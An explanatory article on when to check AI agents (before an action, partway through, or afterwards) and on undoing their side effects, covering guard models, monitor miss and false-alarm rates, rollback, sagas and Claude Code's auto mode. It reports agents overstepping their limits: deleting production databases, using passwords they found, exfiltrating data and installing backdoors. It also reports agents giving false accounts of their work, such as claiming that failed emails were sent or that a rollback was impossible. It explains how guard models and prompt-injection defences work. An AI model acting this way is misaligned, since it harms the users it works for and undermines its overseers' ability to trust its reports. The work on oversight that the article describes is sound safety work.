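# When to intervene on AI agents: before an action, partway through, or after the fact

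## Three points at which an agent can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task is complete. Agents edit files, query databases, buy things and send email. Sometimes they do harm, and the cause may be a malicious user, an attacker who has planted instructions in a web page, or a mistake by the model. People who deploy agents therefore check them, which they can do before an action, partway through, or after the fact.

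A *gate* is a check that must pass before an action takes effect. An *interrupt* stops output or a run that is under way. A *run* is everything an agent does on one task, from the request to the last step. An *after-the-fact review* examines a finished output or run and is followed by repair, sanction or correction. A person, a fixed rule or a *guard model* can do the checking at any of these points. A guard model is a separate model, or a small classifier attached to the main one, that judges whether text or an action is acceptable.

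### One run, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text. Everything else an agent does comes from ordinary software wrapped around the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that software for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions. The model then responds one token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word) at a time, so an application can show the response as it is produced, which is known as streaming. The response either ends the loop with a message to the user or contains a *tool call*, a structured request for outside software to do something. After a tool call, the software performs the operation, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

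Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". It requests an action, and there is always a moment when other software has the request but has not yet acted on it. When an application streams a response, Anthropic sends the details of a tool call in fragments, and the application can read them as a whole once the last fragment arrives.

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records and email the affected customers. The run might go like this.

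1. The software combines the request with a list of the available tools: one searches the customer database, one deletes records, one sends email.
2. The model produces a tool call that searches for records with the same name and postal address. The software runs the search and returns forty pairs.
3. The model produces a second call, which lists one record from each pair for deletion. The software deletes all forty. The result notes that three of them had open orders.
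4. The model writes forty emails, each in its own tool call. Thirty-eight go out and two come back with an error.
5. The model produces its final report: it has removed forty duplicates and emailed every customer affected.

The agent has deleted three real customers, because three of the pairs were a parent and child who share a name and a home. Its report is also false about two of the emails. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 596 agent runs for testing safety checks, uses the same kind of mistake, a failed email reported as sent, to illustrate one of its five types of error. The run described here is short compared with those in *HINTBench*, which average 24 steps, and Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back.

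### What there is to go on at each point

A gate in this run would sit between a tool call and its execution, and would be most useful at step 3. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a gate that receives the task, the history so far and the proposed action. The gate then passes, holds or blocks the action. It has to do so without the result, so nobody knows yet about the three open orders, which are revealed only by the deletion. A careful reviewer could still object that a shared name and address is weak evidence for deleting forty records, and ask for a matching date of birth. A refusal need not end the run. In Anthropic's software, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

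Where the gate is placed matters as much as when it runs. The deletion happens between the employee's request and the final report, so a check on the request would find nothing wrong, and a check on the report's wording probably wouldn't either. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the *side effect* (a change that a tool call makes outside the model). Developers can't do this with every tool. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and they have usually finished by the time the developer's application receives the response.

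An interrupt can come anywhere from the first token to the last step. The evidence available is the unfinished output or run and the results of any steps already taken. A monitor that reads the result of step 3 can see the three open orders. If it stops the run there, forty records are already gone but no emails have been sent. If it stops the run after the twelfth email, twelve customers have already received one. An interrupt can also stop a single response partway through. Stopping the model while it is still writing an email into a tool call prevents the email from being sent, because the request is incomplete. But if the interrupt comes while the final report is streaming to the employee's screen, the employee has already read the first half.

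The time a person has to step in while an agent is working varies a great deal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped. At the 99.9th percentile, it worked for more than 45 minutes.

After the run, a reviewer can inspect every call, every result and the final report, provided someone kept a record. The reviewer may also have a complaint from a customer whose account is gone. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents did, points out that a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. In the example, the report looks perfect when read alone. *PrefixGuard* (2026) compares the records used in a review to an aircraft's black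 box, and a monitor that works during the run to a cockpit alarm.

As a run proceeds, more evidence becomes available, but less of the harm can be prevented. Before step 3, a check could prevent all forty deletions and all forty emails, but the most telling fact is still unknown. Once the deletion has run, that fact is on record, but a check can prevent only the emails. By the time a customer complains, it is too late to prevent anything in this run. Repair is still possible for a deleted record with a backup, but hardly at all for an email. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) repeats a common argument for gates, that some harms become irreversible once the action executes. That is a good reason to check early if an early check can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, which has to be measured.

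### Misses, false alarms and delay

Three quantities describe how well a check performs. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases it lets through. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it stops. The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of tokens or actions, from the start of harm until the check fires.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, measured all three for several monitors of programming agents. They used 108 runs in which the agent did something harmful, such as copying out secret data or installing a hidden backdoor, and 108 runs in which it did the same tasks properly. Each monitor judged one proposed action at a time, before execution and without seeing later ones. One monitor was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model instructed to judge safety. Another was a list of 847 text patterns associated with security problems. The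 counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Monitor | Harmful runs missed (of 108) | Miss rate | Clean runs flagged (of 108) | False alarm rate | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 5 | 4.6% | 6 | 5.6% | −0.4 |
| List of text patterns | 15 | 13.9% | 84 | 77.8% | −5.0 |

A delay of −5 means that the pattern list flagged a run, on average, five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because harmless code happened to match a pattern. The list is credited with catching 93 of the 108 harmful runs, but only 23% of those flags came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it, about the same as random timing (24%). For the language model, the figure was 89%, with a median delay of zero. A low miss rate on its own can therefore make a check look much better than it is.

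Because these monitors judged actions before execution, a delay of zero means that the harmful action never ran. For a monitor that reads results, a delay of zero would mean that one harmful action had already taken effect. "Within three steps" is a generous definition of early, because three actions have taken effect by the end of that window, and in the customer-records run a single action deleted everything.

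Testing on equal numbers of harmful and clean runs also makes a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be if harmful runs were rarer. In the larger collection that Felicia and colleagues built, 8.1% of the runs are harmful. In 1,000 runs with that mix, the language model would flag about 77 of the 81 harmful runs and 51 clean ones, so six in ten of its alarms would be real. The pattern list would flag 70 harmful runs and 715 clean ones, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be real, and the people checking them would presumably soon stop reading them.

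Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which they fire. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) reports that, for agents that use websites, the best monitor limited to the agent's visible behaviour caught only about 44% of the runs that were going to fail, even when the operator accepted losing 20% of the runs that would have succeeded. Failing at a task is different from doing harm and may well be harder to spot in advance, but the operator of a monitor that interrupts runs faces the same choice of threshold in either case.

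### How much the later evidence is worth

In HINTBench, Wang and colleagues had models judge complete runs and runs cut off just after the first risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, scored best on the complete runs. Its published scores imply that it missed 50 of 400 risky runs (12.5%) when it had the whole record and 239 of 400 (about 60%) when the record stopped early.

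Some of that rise occurred because the model was more lenient with excerpts. It raised false alarms on 33 of the 136 complete safe runs (24%) but on only 26 of the 400 safe excerpts (6.5%), so a lower threshold would catch some of the misses. But the model also had less information to judge from, and a rise this large is hard to attribute to leniency alone. The test was done offline, and nobody stopped a live agent.

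*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why early judgement is hard. Three language models reread failed runs and rated how much each step had to do with the failure. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in which agents operate simulated apps, they rated only 11.3% of steps highly relevant. The first of these came on average 62.8% of the way through, or around the thirteenth step in a run of twenty. These were again task failures, not necessarily harmful ones, and the models rated the steps in hindsight.

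The *StepShield* result seems to point the other way, since a small model caught most harmful runs at the step where the harm began. The kind of harm probably explains the difference. *StepShield* is full of actions that look bad in themselves, such as mining cryptocurrency on someone else's machine. The language model's timing was perfect on that category and weaker on subtle changes of access permissions, where 72% of its flags came within the window. In HINTBench, agents skip a confirmation or lose track of what they have done, without any attacker or malicious request. The deletion of the three customers resembles the HINTBench failures, because the tool call is exactly what the employee asked for and only facts from outside it reveal the mistake. A gate should do well against actions that look wrong in themselves, and much less well against reasonable-looking actions that rest on a false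 belief.

A reviewer with more evidence can still misdiagnose a failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which analysis after the event identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2% of the time. A reviewer of the customer-records run would quickly learn that something had gone wrong, but would find it harder to trace the error to the choice of search criteria in step 2.

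### Points on a scale

The three timings are points on a scale, and many real checks fall between them. For example, a check that runs after the deletion and before the first email reviews the deletion but can still block the emails. It can also use more information than any check before step 3, because the open orders are now on record. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that can run at this point. When a tool returns its result, the system compares what the agent is doing with the goal of the task. If the agent has strayed from the goal, the system adds a correction to the result, so that the correction is in the prompt when the model makes its next choice. Claude Code lets developers attach their own checks before and after every tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, a check before the call can block it, while a check after it can only pass a message to the model, because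 the tool has already run.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places its check later still, just before the agent's final message reaches the user. The check evaluates the message together with the tool calls behind it. In the example, it could catch the false claim about the two emails and hold back the report, but it would come too late to help the three customers.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, treat the checking of a text response as a question of timing. Running a guard model after every token allows early intervention, but the model has to judge fragments. Running it once, after the last token, gives it the full context but comes too late to stop anything during generation. Their system runs at the end of each sentence.

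For a check to be a gate, the software must also wait for its result. OpenAI lets developers check the user's request either before the agent starts or while it runs, and recommends checking while it runs when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. If that check takes three seconds and the agent deletes records after two, the check can only review the deletion after the fact, even if the developer meant it as a gate.

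## What can be undone: displayed text and tool side effects

The value of a late check depends on how much of the harm can still be undone, as well as on the check's accuracy. Suppose a monitor stops the customer-records run just after the deletion. If the shop has a backup, it restores the records and loses a few minutes. Without a backup, the monitor still prevents the emails to forty people, but the three deleted customer accounts can't be recovered.

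### The output commit problem

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computer systems met this difficulty long before AI agents existed. Their usual defence against crashes is rollback recovery. A program periodically saves its state as a checkpoint, and after a crash it restarts from a checkpoint and loses only the work done since. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, describe a problem that arises when several programs exchange messages. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint older than the message. B has now received a message that A's restored state has no record of sending. To make the two consistent, B has to roll back as well, and so may every program that B has sent messages to since.

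Rollback works as long as every recipient of the system's output can go back too. A printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot take back the money it has handed to a customer. The system must therefore hold any output to the outside world until it can guarantee that it can recover the state that produced it. Engineers call this the output commit problem. Solving it takes time, which Elnozahy and colleagues measure by how long each output waits and how much the whole system slows down.

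Saving an agent's state is not enough, and somebody or something also has to check its output before it is released. The survey covers only programs that stop when they fail, not ones that carry on and produce wrong results. An agent can carry on with a false belief, for example that a parent and child are one customer, and saving that belief perfectly does not make the email safe to send.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, the text the model reads, from the state of the world. Software can always restore the context by cutting it back to an earlier point, but whether it can restore the world depends on what the agent did.

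Restoring only the context can cause new harm. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money just before its software crashes. The software restarts from a checkpoint made before the transfer, so the restored context has no record of it and the model requests the transfer again. A bank can catch duplicates by comparing reference numbers, but the model generates a new number, so the bank accepts the second payment. Older recovery methods avoid this problem by logging every unpredictable event and replaying it exactly, but they fail if the model writes its request afresh. None of the 12 agent frameworks that *ACRFence* surveys guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

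### Four classes of side effect

The table sorts side effects by what it takes to undo them. A *compensating action* offsets the effect of an earlier, irreversible action.

| Class | What undoes it | Examples | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | A copy saved beforehand | An edited file; a deleted record with a backup | The copy is missing, or restoring it erases later work |
| Reversible | An inverse command | Adding a label to a record; moving a file | Someone has already acted on the change |
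| Compensable | A compensating action | A card payment; a hotel booking with a cancellation fee | Some loss remains, or the compensation fails |
| Final | Nothing | A customer list sent to a stranger; a deletion with no backup | |

*Revisable by Design* uses a similar scheme but puts everything reversible in a single class. The distinction between a saved copy and an inverse command matters for timing, because a check that runs after the action can restore a copy only if somebody saved it beforehand.

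Sources classify sent messages differently. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its screens, classifies a mistaken notification as compensable because a second message can cancel it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classifies email as irreversible. The right classification probably depends on the harm. A second email can correct a wrong appointment time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential attachment.

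*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the agent can write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first condition, so it cannot undo a leak.

They then rated 536 tools that agents can use. By their draft labels, 333 of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do, 115 (57%) are irreversible, 39 are hard to recover from, 18 are compensable and 31 are restorable. These labels are rough. AI helped to draft them, and when one of the two authors reviewed 148, again with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft did. The figures also don't measure how often agents use each tool. Still, they suggest that irreversible effects are common enough to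 matter in ordinary deployments.

A tool's name also doesn't determine its class, because the same command can be reversible in one setting and destroy data in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. In the versions they tested, Chrome and Firefox restored the contents of a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text from a richer editor.

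Delay can also make an action harder to undo safely. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent that edits a file and a colleague who edits it afterwards. In all eight tests, restoring the whole file from its snapshot erased the colleague's work. A method that compares three versions of the file removed only the agent's edit in the four tests where the two had changed different paragraphs. Where both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the new row. This result would pass a test that only compares the restored state with the original.

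### Two deleted databases

Two well-known incidents show how much recovery depends on where the copies are and who can reach them.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live production database during a code freeze. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, in *Oopsie, Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*, put the loss at records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The rollback did work, and his posts, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, show that he found this out the same day.

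Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. In both accounts the data could be restored, although the agent's output had described the deletion as final. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's own documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. This suggests that operators should check the backup system, rather than rely on the agent, to find out what is recoverable. Replit afterwards began to separate development and production databases automatically, so that an agent working on a development database could not reach a production one.

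The second incident took longer to repair. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that on 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and all the backups of its storage volume. It did this with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

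PocketOS had backups, but they were on the same volume as the live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported Crane's complaint that Railway's software let one request wipe both without asking for confirmation. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand, and then Railway recovered the data from its own systems. A less reliable account, ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), says the recovery took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in. If so, most of the outage was probably spent finding someone who could restore the data. Under Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, the deletion was never exactly restorable by PocketOS, because recovery needed another company's help.

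Restoring the data did not make up for the hours the rental companies had spent without their reservations. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that Railway afterwards extended its delayed-deletion policy, under which it keeps deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it. With this policy, a reviewer can reverse a mistaken deletion only if they find it within those 48 hours.

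### Sagas and compensating actions

Many runs mix actions from several classes, and databases have a well-developed way to unwind them. An ordinary database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. To guarantee this, the database may have to block other users from the data involved until the transaction ends, which is tolerable for milliseconds but not for hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect immediately and has a compensating transaction. The database guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did.

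Suppose the shop runs its customer-records task as a saga, with an added step that deals with open orders.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the forty records to an archive | Delete the archive copy |
| 2 | Cancel open orders on those accounts and refund them | Reinstate the orders and charge the cards again |
| 3 | Delete the forty records | Insert the records again from the archive |
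| 4 | Email the customers, one at a time | Send a correction |

After the twelfth email, a monitor detects that three of the customer records deleted as duplicates belonged to separate people. The software stops the run and works backwards through its steps. It sends twelve corrections, restores the forty records, reinstates three orders and deletes the archive copy. The records have to be restored before the orders because each order must belong to a customer record.

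Suppose a compensating action fails. One of the cancelled orders was for the last coat in its size, and the shop has since sold that coat to someone else. The software could retry after a brief network fault, but retrying can't restore this order. An employee has to decide whether to offer a different coat, a voucher or an apology. Until then, the software should keep the archive copy and record which steps it has compensated and which it has not. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi and colleagues label such a case "unresolved" and report it to the operator. They use "leaked" when an irreversible effect occurred before the decision to abort.

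A saga whose compensations all succeed ends in an outcome that the business decided in advance to accept, but it does not restore the earlier state. Each step is visible as soon as it takes effect, so a customer who tried to log in during the run would have found no account. Twelve people have received two puzzling emails, and the refunds and new charges remain on three card statements.

In a conventional system, programmers write the compensating actions for a known sequence of steps. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its operator must either prepare a compensation for every tool or let a model generate one. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, in which a language model generates the compensations when it plans the work. *POLAR* itself derives a recovery sequence from a structured description of the tools and shows it to the approver before the action runs, so they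 can see whether recovery is possible.

### Undo systems for agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for letting agents act first and checking afterwards. They argued that people find it hard to judge code or commands by reading them and easier to judge the results. This approach requires a way to undo actions, and they designed two. In the first, a language model writes an inverse for each command, and the system tests the pair on a small mock-up of the database. Other users can keep working, but the inverse may be wrong. In the second, the system keeps a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees that the change can be undone but slows the database. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, they proposed restricting what the agent may do, which they called damage confinement. A user might let it read email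 but not send any. They built a working prototype but did not measure how often recovery succeeded.

Rollback is still unusual in agent systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that 27 of 435 works offered it in any form, and that even fewer offered a way to undo effects outside the agent.

Most of the recent progress has been in snapshots. *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps a hidden version history of the agent's working folder, with an entry for every step. Restoring an earlier step removes files the agent has created since, reverses its edits and brings back files it deleted. Anything outside the folder stays as it is. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), restoring only the files also leaves running programs inconsistent with them, because a program started after the snapshot still holds the later state in memory.

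Saving everything used to be slow. *DeltaBox* reports that a snapshot of a whole virtual machine takes 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds. *Planarian* (2026) made snapshots fast enough to take after every tool call. It added 1% to the running time on nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots, and less than 3% on 16 software build tasks, compared with 59%. Inside an isolated workspace, then, slowdown is no longer much of a reason to go without an undo.

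A snapshot helps only if something triggers the restoration. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that restores the files whenever a command fails. It would not reverse a mistaken deletion that ran without an error. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a better trigger. Its agents repair faults in cloud computing systems and record each action. If a repair makes the system worse, according to a numerical measure of severity, a separate agent undoes it and the repair agents try something else. STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents, and its designers credit much of this to the ability to undo and retry. Cloud repair suits the method unusually well because the damage shows up quickly in measurements, whereas no comparable measurement would have revealed that two customers shared a name.

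In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how completely several methods restore a workspace. They scripted five failures of a coding agent, ran each three times, rolled back, and checked whether the task could resume. Cordon passed all 15 checks, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds. The simple restore command in Git, the standard version control tool, passed none. It left a median of 73 differences, partly because it ignores files Git has not been told to track. A more thorough pair of Git commands passed 12 and failed where the agent had changed file permissions. The test is small and the researchers wrote the failures themselves, but it shows that an undo command can finish without reporting an error and still leave much of the agent's work in place.

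None of this helps with final effects such as sent email, so Cordon and Atomix use the old answer to the output commit problem and hold the action back. When the agent calls the email tool, Atomix stores the message, tells the agent it is queued, and sends it only when the whole group of related actions is ready to become permanent. Mohammadi and colleagues compared this with other methods in 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, for example because a later step had failed. They separately gave agents customer-service tasks and made 30% of tool calls go wrong, a rate they chose as a stress test. A task counted as clean only if it left no duplicate or stray effects.

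| Method | Unwanted emails sent (of 500) | Clean tasks with 30% of calls faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 57% |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 | 53% |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 | 0–7% |
| No protection | 500 | 0–7% |

The saga did badly on email because it acts first and compensates later. The checkpoint method sent unwanted emails when a tool failed or timed out, because the restored agent repeated its calls. On the customer-service tasks, the checkpoint method had 16 clean runs out of 30 and Atomix had 17, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two older methods that also hold a message until confirmation sent no unwanted emails either, once programmers had set them up for the email tool. The benefit therefore comes from holding messages and is not unique to Atomix.

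Waiting also gives a check more evidence. Cordon lets the agent work on a private copy of the files, keeps messages in an outbox, and examines everything together before any of it takes effect. In the customer-records run, such a check would cover the list of forty deletions, the note about three open orders and the forty draft emails. It would have nearly all the evidence of an after-the-fact review and could still block the actions. In 45 risky workflows that Chen, Dong and colleagues constructed, Cordon stopped every harmful effect in time. Their versions of existing defences, most of which looked at one prompt, tool call or output at a time, stopped the harm in 14 workflows, noticed it too late in 5 and missed it in 26.

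Holding effects back has limits. A task that needs an answer to its first email cannot wait until the end to send it. The agent also loses information. In the customer-records run, the two emails that failed would fail only after the agent had written its report if sending were delayed. When the system releases forty messages, it sends them one after another, so a fault after the twelfth leaves the other 28 unsent. Above all, somebody has to label each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately labelled email as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out.

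These systems cannot reach actions that bypass them or records held by other organisations. The data security company Rubrik has sold a "rewind" function for agents since August 2025, which restores files, databases and code from snapshots. One of its managers warned in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo. Stock exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades, but it is unusual for an outside organisation to agree in advance to reverse actions. *Task-State Governance* recommends that an interface with an undo button plainly mark which steps the button will not reverse, so that users do not rely on it for those.

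### Displayed text

Text on a screen is also output to the outside world. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues class the final answer to the user with messages and network requests. An application can delete a paragraph it has already shown, but the reader has still read it. Some applications therefore buffer text until it passes a check, which is a form of output interruption.

The recipient is often another program, which may act on the text much faster than a person would. For example, a script can run the first command in a response while the model is still writing the second. Withdrawing the response then means undoing whatever the script did, just as program B had to go back when program A did. This may be possible if the same operator controls both programs and has kept snapshots. If the script has placed an order with a supplier, the operator has to rely on compensating actions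 instead.

When a person has read something false, the compensating action is a correction. Psychologists have found that people often keep using a false claim in their reasoning even after they have read, understood and accepted that it was wrong. They call this the continued influence effect. Corrections tend to work less well after a delay or when people have seen the claim several times, which is a reason to correct false outputs quickly.

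Estimates of the effect's size vary. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), by Chan and Albarracín, concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science, such as the story that COVID-19 vaccines contained microchips, were on average unsuccessful. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), by Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, gives the figures behind that conclusion. Across 75 studies and 245 results, corrections moved beliefs in the right direction by an average of about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.26, so the data were compatible with no benefit.

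Butler and colleagues dispute that result and maintain that corrections work. Chan and Albarracín (2025) restated their conclusion in reply and noted that they had combined several kinds of correction study. The true average effect of corrections on science claims is therefore uncertain.

Research on eyewitnesses is more encouraging. In these experiments, people see an event, receive false details about it, and later learn that some of those details were wrong. A meta-analysis from Blank, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, covered 25 such studies and found that the later warning cut the effect of the false details to less than half on average. This may be the closer parallel to an agent's mistake, because the employee in the example has no strong convictions about whether two emails arrived and would probably accept a correction more readily than someone who distrusts vaccines.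 But part of the effect remained even though everyone in the experiments received the warning. An employee who reads the false report, closes the window and tells a manager that every customer has been informed may never see the correction, and the manager almost certainly won't see it.

Corrections also don't help when text is harmful because it is accurate, as when an agent displays another customer's address or working instructions for a weapon. The reader has the information and can copy it within seconds. Only a check that runs before the text appears can prevent the harm.

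## Automated checks before an action runs

In March 2026 Anthropic described an *auto mode* for Claude Code, in which a guard model makes most of the approval decisions that users used to make. It began as an optional preview, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default mode on every plan.

### From tool call to verdict

Claude Code holds each tool call from the model while the checks run. Fixed rules run first because they are fast and always give the same result for the same call. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, two kinds of calls run without further checks: those that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, and edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse with version control.

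Users can add their own rules, such as one that always permits a code formatter. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these. A rule that permits every command beginning with "python" also permits a Python program that deletes a database. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of the people running its agent internally used this rule.

Fixed rules can block calls as well as approve harmless ones. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate made entirely of formal rules. In tests that included customer-service tasks, the gate blocked 572 calls for lack of authorisation, including 338 changes the customer had not confirmed. It blocked another 411 for coming in the wrong order, usually because the agent had not yet verified the customer's identity. This approach works where a business can write down its policy precisely.

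Much of what people want from an agent is harder to put in that form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the plain-English security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with its built-in permission rules. A classifier estimated that the rules could enforce 16.6% of the instructions, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. For instance, enforcing "Never commit secrets" requires checking what a file contains, but a permission rule can match only a command, a file path or a web domain.

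The guard model checks actions that the rules don't decide. In auto mode, these are shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to external services and changes to files outside the project. Its prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, a list of exceptions, a description of the code repositories and services the user trusts, and an instruction to treat anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code, and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

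A gate can return four verdicts: allow the action, deny it, tell the agent to revise it, or ask a person. Auto mode's guard model only allows or denies, but its denials include a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, so they are in effect requests to revise. After repeated denials, the software asks the user. The gate in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) treats "provide corrective feedback" as a separate verdict and alerts a person once the agent has used up its retries.

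The designer also has to decide what happens when the guard model gives no usable answer. The gate in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) blocks the action after an error or a timeout, and Claude Code does the same. This is safe, but it can block many permitted actions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Code's guard with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused all 197 requests for a detailed judgement. The resulting blocks cut misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but raised false alarms on a separate set of 224 permitted actions from 23 to 134.

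### What the guard model reads

Auto mode's guard model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code strips out the agent's own prose, including its explanations of what it is doing, and the results of earlier calls.

The guard model does not see the agent's prose, which might mislead it. For example, an agent may wrongly write that the user has already agreed to a deletion, and the guard model may believe it. The guard model does not see tool results either, because they are the main route for *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read. This keeps a malicious web page from misleading the guard model directly. Anthropic also argues that the guard model rarely needs to see the page. If the agent tries to send passwords to an outside address, the action conflicts with the user's request whatever prompted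 it. A separate check scans tool results on their way to the agent and attaches a warning to any that look like an attack.

Anthropic also tested the guard model with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It missed the fewest of these actions when it saw only tool calls, but then it also blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

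Hiding the results from the guard model leaves gaps. If an agent cancels "job abc123", the guard model cannot check whether that ID came from a database or the agent made it up. In the customer-records run, the search call would show that the agent had matched records on name and address, but the guard model would not have the forty pairs. Hiding the reasoning also means that the guard model misses a harmful plan stated there if the actions look innocent. Anthropic regards monitoring the reasoning as a separate, complementary check.

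The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex reads shortened tool results and can look things up. Anthropic's checks now also use some facts that were previously left out. The guard model gets the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the gate checks whether the destination is public or private before code is uploaded. These facts are presumably harder for an attacker to forge than the text of a web page.

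### Why a second stage adds misses

Auto mode's guard model checks actions in a two-stage *cascade*. The first stage is a quick check of every action, in which the model outputs a single token, block or allow, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage follows, in which it reads the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions need only the first stage.

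Anthropic tested the first stage alone and then both stages together. The harmless actions were 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work. One set of harmful actions contained 52 real cases of "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for instance by using a password it happened to find. The other contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

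| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage made false alarms much rarer and misses more common, as any cascade of this kind tends to do. The gate blocks an action only if both stages object to it, and the second stage examines only actions that the first has flagged. It can overturn those flags, including correct ones, but it cannot catch anything the first stage missed. The published rates imply that it cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage had flagged, along with 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks.

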